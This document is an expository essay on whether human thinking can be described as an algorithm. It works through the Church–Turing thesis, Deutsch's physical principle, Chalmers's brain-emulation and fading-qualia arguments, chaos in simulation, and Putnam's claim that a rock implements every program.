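# Whether humans can be viewed as algorithms, and what follows for the meaning of general intelligence

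## What an algorithm is, and four ways a person might be one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) most often means a machine that matches people over a wide range of mental tasks. One common argument that such a machine is possible is that humans have general intelligence, an algorithm could do human thinking, and computers run algorithms, so a computer could in principle be as generally intelligent as a person. The idea is as old as the field. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, as Rapaport (2022) recounts in *Will AI Succeed?*.

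How good the argument is depends on what "algorithm" means, and on what exactly someone is claiming when they call a person one.

### One small algorithm, worked twice

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that turns inputs into outputs step by step. In Rapaport's definition, "exact" means that whoever or whatever carries out the instructions must be able to do each one in a finite time and then "know" what to do next.

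Binary notation uses only 0s and 1s, in columns that stand, from the right, for ones, twos, fours, eights and sixteens. To add 1011 (eleven) and 0110 (six), a person with a pencil works from right to left, counting the 1s in each column, including any 1 carried from the column before. If the count is 0 or 2, she writes 0, and if it is 1 or 3, she writes 1. If it is 2 or 3, she also carries a 1 to the next column.

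| Column | Digits | Carried in | Count of 1s | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sixteens | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading from the bottom row up gives the answer 10001, which is seventeen in binary. She can get it without knowing what the digits stand for.

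A wooden machine can add using a rocker in each column, tipped left for 0 and right for 1. A marble that lands on a rocker tips it the other way. If the rocker stood at 0, the marble then drops out of the machine; if it stood at 1, the marble rolls on to the next column to the left. If the rockers start at 1011, a marble dropped into the twos column tips that rocker to 0, then rolls on and tips the fours rocker to 1. A second marble, dropped into the fours column, tips the fours and eights rockers to 0 and the sixteens rocker to 1, leaving the rockers at 10001. With pencil or marbles, an even number of 1s leaves a 0 in the column, and each pair of 1s carries a 1 to the next column on the left.

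Müller (2009) notes in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* that Schickard, Pascal and Leibniz were building mechanical calculators in the seventeenth century. An electronic computer adds with switches arranged to much the same effect. Müller also borrows Wittgenstein's distinction between *following* a rule, which requires understanding it, and *acting according to* a rule, which anything can do. The woman with the pencil may be doing either, while the marbles only act according to a rule.

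Logicians traditionally worked with a narrower notion, the "effective method". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method must finish in a finite number of steps, require no insight, and be something a person could in principle carry out with pencil and paper. A person's thinking does not produce one answer and stop, so arguments about minds use the wider notion now common in computer science, which allows an algorithm to use random numbers and to keep interacting with its surroundings.

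### Turing's clerk

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person, usually a clerk, who calculated by following rules for a living. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to prove that no rule-governed method can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. He needed an account of all possible methods to prove this, and he developed one by asking what a human computer can do.

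Turing supposes that the clerk writes on paper divided into squares, with one symbol to a square. The number of different symbols is finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once (nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number) and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time. The symbols in view and the clerk's "state of mind" determine the next step, in which the clerk changes one symbol or moves to a nearby square, and may enter a new state of mind. The number of states of mind that matter is also finite. In the addition above there are two, "nothing carried" and "one carried".

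A machine can do all of this. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that sits on one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists what to print or erase, which way to move, and which state comes next.

Turing argued that a "state of mind" need not contain anything a machine lacks. He imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets the whole job. To carry on, the clerk needs a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and it is just more symbols. Turing himself described all such arguments as appeals to intuition. The logician Kurt Gödel objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit. Turing's list seems to describe someone doing sums by rote accurately. It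 is much less obvious that it describes a lifetime's thinking, though he did not claim that it did.

Turing then showed how to write any machine's table as a string of symbols. The table for a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever becomes a 47-digit number. One particular machine, the universal machine, can read such a string from the start of its tape and compute whatever the described machine computes. So one device can run every program, given enough time and tape. Ordinary computers are universal machines except that their memory is limited. People are too, in a way. Turing wrote in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine".

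The best-known task that no Turing machine can do is the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if the program would stop and stopping if it would not. When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. Textbooks often credit this result to Turing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to Martin Davis in the early 1950s, and adds that the proof limits Turing machines and not every conceivable machine. A person who could reliably answer every halting question would be doing something no algorithm can do, but nobody is known to have that ability.

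### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules. Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim, also in 1936. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists three kinds of evidence for the thesis. First, a Turing machine can do every rule-governed calculation examined so far. Second, the known ways of building new calculations out of old ones all have counterparts for Turing machines. Third, several very different attempts to define "calculable by rule" have all produced the same set of functions.

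That strongly supports the thesis, but the thesis covers only what a human clerk can do when working by rote, not everything a brain does. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls confusing the two the Church–Turing fallacy, and people who should know better commit it. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher recounts opening a new encyclopedia and finding, in an entry under his own name, the statement that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes".

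Applying Turing's analysis of clerks to brains requires a further assumption. A common choice is the physical Church–Turing thesis, the much stronger claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical system as closely as wanted. Turing's analysis does not support this claim, whose truth depends on the laws of physics.

### Four claims

People who call a human being an algorithm may mean any of four things.

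They may mean only that people can follow algorithms. The pencil addition is one example, and long division, which Searle (2002) uses in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, is another. Nobody disputes this, but it proves very little, because the same person does plenty of things, such as getting a joke, without consciously following rules.

Or they may mean that an algorithm could simulate a person. Given what the person sees and hears, it would respond as that person would, or closely enough. This leaves open how the brain works. Forecasters simulate hurricanes on computers, but as Müller points out, that does not make a hurricane a computational system. Searle, a leading critic of the idea that minds are programs, thinks it obvious that a computer could simulate a brain, in the sense that it could simulate the weather or the New York stock market. But he says this follows "trivially" from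 Church's thesis, which is the faulty inference described above. He may be right about the conclusion, but it needs another argument.

A third meaning is that the brain *implements* an algorithm: it actually carries the algorithm out, as the rockers carry out addition. On one account in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this would mean that one of the brain's biological functions is to manipulate features of nerve impulses, such as their rate or timing, according to algorithms. If so, silicon chips with the right organisation could do the same computation.

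It is hard to say what counts as implementing an algorithm. Searle argues that on the textbook definition the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) attributes to the philosopher David Chalmers the reply that a system implements an algorithm only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. The marble machine passes this test because it would still have produced the right sum if its rockers had been set differently, but there is no reason to think the wall would pass. Searle grants that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that physical states count as symbols only for someone who interprets them that way, and the reply about other inputs does not obviously answer this.

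The boldest meaning is that a person *is* an algorithm. This is odd if taken literally, because algorithms, as Rapaport notes, are abstract mathematical entities, and people are physical. The more careful version is that having a mind consists in running the right program, regardless of what runs it.

The argument for AGI does not depend on this last claim. It is enough that a person can be simulated, which follows if the brain implements an algorithm that accounts for its thinking, because a universal machine can run that algorithm too. Simulated thinking can produce real results, unlike a simulated hurricane, which gets nobody wet. Thinking produces things like answers and plans, and a simulated answer to a question is an answer. Rapaport's example is a computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach, which really does write music, good or bad. Even simulating a person is more than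 the argument strictly requires. A machine might match people at every task by methods that no brain uses, so AGI could be possible even if no program could reproduce a human being.

None of the four claims settles whether such a machine would be conscious. Searle accepts that computers can simulate brains but denies that running a program is ever enough for a mind. Chalmers holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained causal organisation have the same experiences. They could see the same machine pass the same tests and still disagree about whether it is conscious. Even the claim that a person is an algorithm settles the question only for someone who already believes that an algorithm determines experience.

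### Strong and weak computationalism

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation carried out by the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, it was orthodox for many years but has more recently come under pressure from rival approaches. Fitz distinguishes a strong version, which holds that the mind is a computational system and thinking is computation, from a weak one. Weak computationalism holds that any adequate scientific theory of thinking will be computational, whether or not minds are literally computers.

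The strong version implies that a machine running the right program would have a mind, so all of Searle's objections apply to it. The weak version seems less controversial, but some researchers criticize it too, arguing that thinking is a continuous process that couples brain, body and surroundings, and that dividing it into discrete steps may lose something essential.

The weak version supports less about AGI than it seems to. It describes the form a good theory of thinking would take, but nobody may ever have a theory complete enough to run as a program. The argument does not need the strong version either, since a machine could do what people do even if we had not settled what minds are.

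### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. An algorithm can do human thinking. Given the same inputs as a person, it would produce answers, plans and decisions as good as the person's.
2. A universal machine can run any algorithm, if it has enough time and memory.
3. Some physically possible computer has enough speed and memory to run the algorithm in premise 1 at a useful pace.
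4. Humans are generally intelligent.
5. General intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, so a machine that does as well as humans over the same range of tasks has it too.
6. Therefore AGI is possible in principle.

Turing's work makes premise 2 secure. Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 1, which Rapaport defends by arguing that no proof that thinking is uncomputable has won general acceptance. This means the premise could be true, but it doesn't show that it is.

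Without premise 3, premise 1 would be too easy to satisfy. A table that lists a good reply to every possible hour of typed conversation is an algorithm of a sort, but it would need more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Premises 4 and 5 depend on what "general" means. The words "in principle" limit the conclusion, because an algorithm can exist without anyone being able to find it.

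Three further claims often travel with the conclusion. Nothing in the six lines supports them:

- AGI will arrive soon. This needs evidence about the pace of progress, and about whether people can find the algorithm as well as run it.
- AGI will be transformative. This depends on what such machines would cost, how fast they would work and what people would let them do.
- AGI will be dangerous. This needs premises about what the machines would aim at and whether people could control them.

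## The argument from physics: a brain is matter, and matter can be simulated

The most direct support for premise 1, that an algorithm can do human thinking, comes from physics and takes no view on what thinking is. It has three steps:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical system as closely as wanted.
3. So some program would respond to a brain's inputs as the brain does.

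Most people in this debate accept step 1. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who hold that AGI is impossible, defend a version of strict materialism in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Step 2 is the physical Church–Turing thesis, and the argument depends almost entirely on it.

### Deutsch's principle

The best-known form of the thesis comes from David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) proposes that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system, including anything someone could experiment on. "Perfectly" means that no one could distinguish the computer from the system by experimenting with inputs and outputs. If the system behaves randomly, the computer must produce the same outcomes with the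 same probabilities. "Finite means" requires that each step take some minimum time, involve only a finite part of the machine, and follow a rule that someone could write down in full.

Turing's machine fails this test in classical physics. Classical quantities such as position vary continuously, so even one pendulum has more possible states than there are finite strings of symbols. Most of those states therefore have no exact description that the machine could take as input. The machine can approximate them, but Deutsch required a perfect simulation.

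He therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose memory elements can hold blends of 0 and 1 as well as either value alone. He argued that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of distinguishable states. A Turing machine can compute every function of whole numbers that this computer can, so the quantum computer does not solve the halting problem.

According to the theory of black holes, a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states. Deutsch pointed to the theory's implication that a region with boundary area *A* has at most exp(*Ac*³/4ħ*G*) such states, where *c* is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, roughly the size of a head, specifying the state would take at most about 10⁶⁸ bits, which is finite but more memory than anyone could build.

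In 1985 Deutsch compared his principle to the conservation of energy, in that no single experiment could refute it but it would fall if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He wrote that whether nature obeys the principle "must remain open" until physicists know more. Deutsch (2018) makes a stronger claim, recalling that he "proved Turing's conjecture from quantum theory". The earlier wording fits the 1985 paper better, because the paper's result is about quantum systems with finitely many states, and it is a further claim that the world contains only such systems.

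### From the principle to AGI

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch concludes that AGI "must be possible". He argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run a program that emulates, in arbitrarily fine detail, everything the laws of physics require objects, including brains, to do. Searle had dismissed the idea that the mind is a program as the latest in a line of metaphors that included steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch answers that universality follows from the known laws of physics and so is not a metaphor.

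Step 2, as stated above, is Deutsch's 1985 principle with two reasonable changes. "Perfectly" has become "in arbitrarily fine detail", and the quantum computer has become a general-purpose one. Nielsen, in *Quantized*, recommends asking only for approximation to any desired degree, and adds that quantum computers do not enlarge the class of processes that computers can simulate in principle. They are faster, sometimes by so much that using a conventional computer would be impractical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this modified version the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, because Stephen Wolfram proposed something similar in the same year, and lists its truth as an open question.

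*Why no AGI?*, a 2015 post on the blog Conscious Entities, objects that many everyday things have no satisfactory physical description. No list of arrangements of atoms covers every possible vehicle, let alone every possible game. This would be a serious problem for anyone trying to define intelligence atom by atom, but much less of one for someone copying a particular brain. A detailed enough simulation of a particular car would behave like that car, even if the programmer had never defined "vehicle".

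### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers a version that is closer to engineering. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI, by which he means artificial intelligence of at least human level. He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a war or a decision not to build it prevents it. By "machine" he means a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of every other organ seem to, and by "before long" he means within centuries.

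Emulating a brain in this sense means simulating its internal processes closely enough to "replicate approximate patterns of behavior", which is far less demanding than Deutsch's perfect simulation.

Chalmers supports the second premise partly with the physical thesis and partly with science's record of getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. He needs both because the thesis implies only that a suitable program exists, while his premise is that people will have one. Landgrebe and Smith dispute that premise, arguing that nobody can obtain the models such a program requires.

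Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so he sets aside Searle's doubts about whether an emulation would really have a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain exploits physics that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computational system. If brains use such physics, engineers could build devices that use it too. This reply saves his conclusion but gives up premise 1, and no ordinary computer could run the resulting AI.

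The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is that something nonphysical helps steer the brain. He has some sympathy with dualism, the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical influences what the brain does. He says the matter is not entirely settled.

### The existence-proof argument

A shorter argument is that general intelligence must be possible in machines because humans have it. Chalmers makes a related argument that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He notes that evolution may have needed a history too complicated to repeat, or enormous luck.

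One reply is that a thing's existence does not prove that it could have come about in any other way. On this view, the existence of human brains does not prove that someone could grow a brain in a vat, let alone that a computer running software could do the same job. The reply's second point is that software cannot perfectly simulate even much simpler things, such as a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another.

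The first half of this reply is correct. Human brains show that matter arranged in one particular way can be generally intelligent. Extending this conclusion to software requires another premise, that a computer can reproduce what matter in that arrangement does. Adding that premise turns the existence proof into the argument from physics. The pendulum needs a longer answer because it looks like a counterexample to step 2 itself.

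### What chaos costs

A double pendulum that swings widely is chaotic. Tiny differences in how it starts grow until they are as large as the motion itself. The same thing happens in a piece of arithmetic that anyone can do on a calculator. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Here are two runs whose starting points differ by one millionth:

| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
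|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.00045 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

By step 20 the first run is useless as a forecast of the second. If *x* is written as sin²(πθ), each step doubles θ, because 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) equals sin²(2πθ). Doubling moves every binary digit of θ one place to the left, and any digit that crosses the point stops mattering, because sin² repeats. So each step uses up one binary digit of the starting value, and a small error doubles on average. One millionth is about 2⁻²⁰, so the forecast lasts about 20 steps. Forecasting 50 more steps takes about 50 more bits, or 15 more decimal digits.

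*Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (Spandl, 2010) shows that, in general, a program needs roughly σ*N* + *p* log₂10 bits of precision to get *p* correct decimal digits after *N* steps, where σ is the number of bits lost per step. σ depends on the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. For this map σ is 1, so six correct digits after 2,000 steps require about 2,020 bits, or 253 bytes. A naive way of tracking the errors loses about two bits a step, but it still needs little memory.

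When a computer loses the path of a chaotic system, it is usually because it stores a fixed number of digits. With 16 binary digits, the computed path is meaningless after 16 steps (*Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations*, 2019). Chaos makes an exact calculation longer but not impossible, and the extra length grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

A real double pendulum is harder to track than a simulated one, because someone has to measure where it starts. Tracking it through 50 more doublings of the error would require measuring the start about a million billion times more finely, so nobody will track a particular double pendulum for long by computer. This limit isn't specific to software, since a second double pendulum, built to match the first as exactly as any workshop could manage, would also soon diverge from it.

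### One brain's exact future, and behaviour typical of that brain

Simulations of chaotic systems are still useful, as Corless (2025) shows in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*. He solved the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system with three variables, twice, with an error tolerance ten times tighter the second time. At time 50, the variables were 2.04, 3.74 and 9.95 in the first run and −3.41, −5.38 and 17.82 in the second. Yet plots of the two runs look the same, and some statistics, such as the share of time the path spends in each region, change little.

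Corless's explanation is that each run exactly solves a slightly disturbed version of the equations, and slight disturbances hardly change the long-run statistics. He thinks this must be true of any useful model of a real system, since no model includes every small disturbance, such as trucks passing the laboratory. Often a computed path also stays close to a true path with a slightly different starting point, which mathematicians call shadowing. But nobody can usually tell whether shadowing holds for a given system, and Corless lists as an open problem why the long-run statistics come out right as often as they do. A badly chosen method can also introduce chaos that is absent from the original equations or suppress chaos that they do produce.

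A simulation of a woman's brain could be built for either of two purposes. One is to predict exactly what that brain will do, down to the word she will say at 4:07 next Tuesday. The other is to produce behaviour typical of that brain, with her knowledge, temper and skill at chess, so that whatever the simulation said at 4:07 would be something she might well have said.

For the argument to work, a simulation only has to reproduce typical behaviour. Premise 1 requires answers, plans and decisions as good as a person's, and Chalmers asks for approximate patterns. Chaos is a serious obstacle to exact prediction, but a much smaller one to reproducing typical behaviour.

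There is also some reason to think that human intelligence survives small disturbances. Brains are warm and noisy, and people stay intelligent when they drink coffee, catch colds or bump their heads. If a person's skill at chess depended on the twentieth decimal place of some voltage in the brain, the vibration from a passing truck would disrupt it. This is an inference from behavior, not a theorem about brains, and Corless's open problem presumably applies to brains as well. Still, anyone who uses the double pendulum to argue against AGI has to argue that intelligence depends on the brain's exact path, and then explain why everyday disturbances don't destroy it.

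### Where the thesis could fail

Even if chaos does not block step 2, other physics might. For example, the brain's behavior might depend on infinitely many decimal places of some continuous quantity. A Turing machine can handle only numbers whose digits a program can generate, and most real numbers have no such program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a familiar equation can start from computable conditions and evolve in a way that no Turing machine can simulate to any desired accuracy. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. In brains, noise would presumably obscure all but the first few digits of any voltage or concentration, and if Deutsch is right that the number of states is finite, the remaining digits make no physical difference.

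Randomness is less of a problem, because an algorithm, in the sense used here, may use random numbers. A program without them cannot produce a truly random sequence, and the encyclopedia reports a dispute about whether real randomness would refute the physical thesis. But Deutsch notes that a Turing machine with a source of random bits can come arbitrarily close to any random process with finitely many discrete states. If a nerve cell fires 30 per cent of the time in some situation, a program can make the simulated cell do the same. The two cells will not fire at the same moments, but they don't need to for the simulation to reproduce typical behaviour.

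That leaves hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. Deutsch himself saw nothing paradoxical in it, and he described how to disprove a false claim that a device can do this. An ordinary computer runs programs that the device has classified as never stopping, and if one of them stops, the claim is false.

One well-studied proposal relies on relativity. In some curved spacetimes, including those around certain rotating, charged black holes, a computer could travel along a path that gives it infinite time to run, while an observer elsewhere waits only a finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. If no signal arrives by the end of the wait, the program never stops. According to the encyclopedia, István Németi and colleagues think humans might build such a device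 some day.

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent an unlimited speed-up. In flat spacetime, more time can pass for a computer than for an observer only if the observer accelerates, and quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat. For an observer who can survive a temperature *T* and waits for a time τ, the speed-up α obeys ln α ≤ π*T*τ, in units where the physical constants equal 1. They find similar bounds in several curved spacetimes. The speed-up can be huge but stays finite, and a finite running time is not enough to settle every halting question. Some of their reasoning depends on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity.

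The 2025 comment *Provability vs. Execution* argues that a sceptic would have to show that nature must solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. Nobody has shown that any proposed hypercomputer is physically realizable. The comment also attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis, which is circular, because a working hypercomputer would refute the physical version of that thesis.

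Some questions about theoretical models of matter are undecidable. Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that for certain rather artificial model materials, finding out whether there is a gap above the lowest energy level is at least as hard as the halting problem. A computer might still be able to simulate such a material from moment to moment without being able to answer every question about it, just as a universal machine can run any program step by step without being able to tell whether it will ever stop. The argument from physics requires only this kind of simulation.

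### A conjecture about nature

Landgrebe and Smith are right to call the physical thesis a conjecture. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three versions of different strength and concludes that nobody knows whether any is correct. Borsten and Kim point out that each physical theory has its own version of the thesis, which may be true or false. The thesis seems false under classical general relativity alone, but adding quantum theory seems to rescue it. Nielsen hopes physicists will one day derive the thesis from the laws of physics, but a derivation would be only as reliable as those laws.

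The argument for AGI needs only the part of the conjecture that covers brains. Brains operate at body temperature and far from any black hole, in conditions where physicists have tested their theories thoroughly. A hypercomputer at the edge of a black hole would refute the thesis without affecting the argument about brains. That argument would fail only if uncomputable physics operated inside the brain and affected what people do. Penrose proposes something like this. Deutsch writes that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation do not find it plausible that quantum computation, or unknown physics beyond it, explains what is special about the brain.

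The larger weakness is that the thesis sets no limit on time or memory, so the program could require impractical amounts of both. A conventional computer generally needs 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* two-state quantum particles in full, so 300 particles would already require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that the brain has roughly 10²⁶ particles. Physics therefore supports premise 1 much better than premise 3, which requires a computer that could run the program at a useful pace. Any simulation that people could run would have to leave out nearly all of the brain's physics, and whether it would still think depends on which details are necessary for thinking.

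## The argument from function: what the brain does for the body is process information

The argument from physics applies equally well to a storm, but few people would conclude that storms compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the same point about rocks, rivers and planetary systems. Saying that the brain implements an algorithm is a stronger claim, because it means that the brain's own changes of state are the steps of the algorithm.

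If the brain can be simulated only in the way a storm can, the one sure way to write a program for it is to simulate its physics, in far more detail than any computer could handle. But if the brain implements an algorithm, most of the physics may not matter. The marble machine adds by rolling marbles over wooden rockers, and a program can add the same numbers without simulating the marbles or the wood.

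According to the argument from function, the brain is a machine of this second sort. Its job in the body is to take in and send out signals, and anything that sent the right ones would do the job as well.

### Replacing the brain but not the spleen

In *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and studies the brain, compares the brain to a mechanical adder, which runs one algorithm fixed by the way it is built. He thinks the brain runs one too, though a vastly more complicated one that nobody has yet worked out. He avoids calling the brain a computer because that makes people ask which part is the hardware and which the software, a question that makes no sense for an adder.

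Some neurons interact directly with the world outside the nervous system, such as retinal cells that respond to light and motor neurons that make muscles contract. Byrnes estimates that such cells make up about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the central nervous system. Most of them are the roughly 200 million cells in the retinas.

Now suppose surgeons removed the other 99.8 per cent and linked the remaining neurons by radio to a computer outside the body. Byrnes claims that if the computer were fast enough and ran the right program, the person would be as competent as before, and as likely to survive and have children.

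The same operation on a spleen, a lung, a muscle or any other organ would fail whatever the program, because a computer cannot concentrate urine, make stomach acid or carry oxygen into the blood.

One commenter replied that the brain looks like a poor candidate for replacement, given that artificial hearts, dialysis machines and insulin pumps already exist. This is a fair point about engineering, but an artificial heart replaces a heart by pumping blood, which a computer connected to the body only by radio could not do. The pancreas passes Byrnes's test only in part, because a program can decide how much insulin to release, but something still has to supply the insulin.

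To the objection that the brain rewires itself as it learns, Byrnes answers that algorithms may do different calculations in different circumstances.

Another commenter complained that Byrnes never defines "algorithm", which made it hard to know what he was claiming. Without a definition, it is unclear whether a knotted wire whose surface repels itself is running an algorithm when it untangles. This commenter also worried that readers would take Byrnes to mean that brains compute in the way computers do. The test doesn't show that, because a fast enough computer could replace the brain even if the brain used some quantum shortcut that an ordinary computer needed 100,000 times as much work to match.

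Byrnes told a different reader that an algorithm is an information-processing task, "something that a Turing machine could do". He answered the complaint itself by saying that the ideas in present and future algorithms textbooks are the right ones for understanding how the brain does useful things, just as the ideas in camera textbooks are right for understanding how the eye captures images.

On the Turing-machine definition, the test nearly restates premise 1. A sceptic doubts that any program would send the right signals, and imagining the operation is no evidence that it would work. The answer about textbooks is more informative, but it is a prediction about what science will find, and the evidence for it has to come from brain models and recordings.

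The comparison with the spleen adds to the argument from physics by showing that a replacement brain only needs to send signals with the right pattern and timing. A muscle contracts when the right impulse arrives, whatever produced it, so the replacement need not match the original in weight, temperature or chemistry. Reproducing the signals could therefore need far less computing than simulating the brain's physics. How much less depends on how much of the brain's inner detail a program must track to get the signals right, which the test cannot determine.

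### One neuron at a time

An older thought experiment makes the replacement gradually. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), a blog post, traces it to the philosophers and cognitive scientists Pylyshyn, Savitt and Cuda. Chalmers gave a well-known version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

In a thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one neuron with a silicon chip that sends the same outgoing signals whenever it receives the same incoming ones. The neighbouring neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway, so they carry on as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until only chips remain. If no single swap changes what the rest of the brain receives, the person's behaviour never changes, and the result is a machine that can do whatever the person could.

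Chalmers uses the story to argue about consciousness. Suppose the all-silicon brain has no experiences. Then experience either vanished at a single swap or faded over many. It seems implausible that replacing one neuron could end experience. But if experience faded, then at some stage the person's experience of colour would be badly washed out while they sincerely insisted that red looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that experience depends on how a system is organised and not on its material.

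Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that this conclusion leaves open whether the laws of nature allow anything other than neurons and their supporting cells to have the right organisation. For performance, that is the main question. The story assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does, and a neuron does more than pass on pulses. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, note that a neuron's firing depends on its energy supply, and that adenosine, a breakdown product of the cell's energy carrier, collects outside cells and damps their firing over longer periods. A chip that only counted incoming pulses would therefore get the firing wrong. Early in the operation, while some of its neighbours are still neurons, a chip would have to detect adenosine and perhaps release some. Once all the neighbours are chips, a stored number can replace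 the adenosine, provided that adenosine's effect on firing follows a rule that a program can carry out.

The thought experiment relies on multiple realisability, the idea that one mental function can run on different materials. Addition can, since people can add with a pencil or with marbles. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that the same holds for mental states such as pain, which creatures with very different bodies seem to share. He thought the best explanation was functionalism, the view that a mental state, like a state of a Turing machine, is defined by what it does. If people and octopuses both feel pain, that would be some evidence for functionalism, but both have neurons, so it would tell us little about whether silicon could have mental states.

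### The rock that runs every program

Putnam later turned against his own theory. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary object implements every algorithm of a certain simple type. If he was right, implementing an algorithm does not distinguish the brain from other ordinary objects. Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that a human and a rock would then have the same functional organisation.

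Chalmers (1996) goes through Putnam's proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A machine has two states, A and B, and switches between them every minute, so over seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. Radiation from a rock's surroundings keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call its condition in each of the seven minutes s1 to s7, then label s1, s3, s5 and s7 "A" and s2, s4 and s6 "B". Under those labels, the rock has gone through ABABABA too. If implementation requires only some labelling under which the sequences match, the rock has run the program, and other labels would make it run others. Searle's claim that his wall implements WordStar rests on much the same idea.

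Chalmers replies that an algorithm also fixes what would have happened in other circumstances. This is easiest to see in a two-state machine with an input, such as a push-button lamp that is off in state A and on in state B. Each press changes the lamp's state, and without a press the state stays the same.

| Time | Rock's condition | Rock's label | Lamp, pressed every minute | Lamp, no press at 12:03 |
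|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | A | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | B | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | A | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | B | A |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | A | B |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | B | A |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | A | B |

The rock matches the lamp as long as somebody presses the button every minute. If nobody presses it at 12:03, the lamp stays off, but the rock still moves on to s4, which is labeled "on". Someone could relabel s4 as "off" to fit the missed press, but that label would be wrong for the run with no missed press. To implement the lamp's rule, the rock would need a single set of labels that worked for both runs.

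Chalmers admits that this reply needs considerable repair. Even under his stricter rule, a rock implements every machine *without* inputs if it contains a clock (a part that runs through a fixed sequence whatever happens) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). He concludes that machines without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

Taking inputs into account doesn't remove the problem entirely. An object that produces the right outputs, and also has a dial and keeps a record of every input, will count as implementing any simple machine with those outputs. For example, suppose a device prints 0 whatever number it receives. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it would count as a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way.

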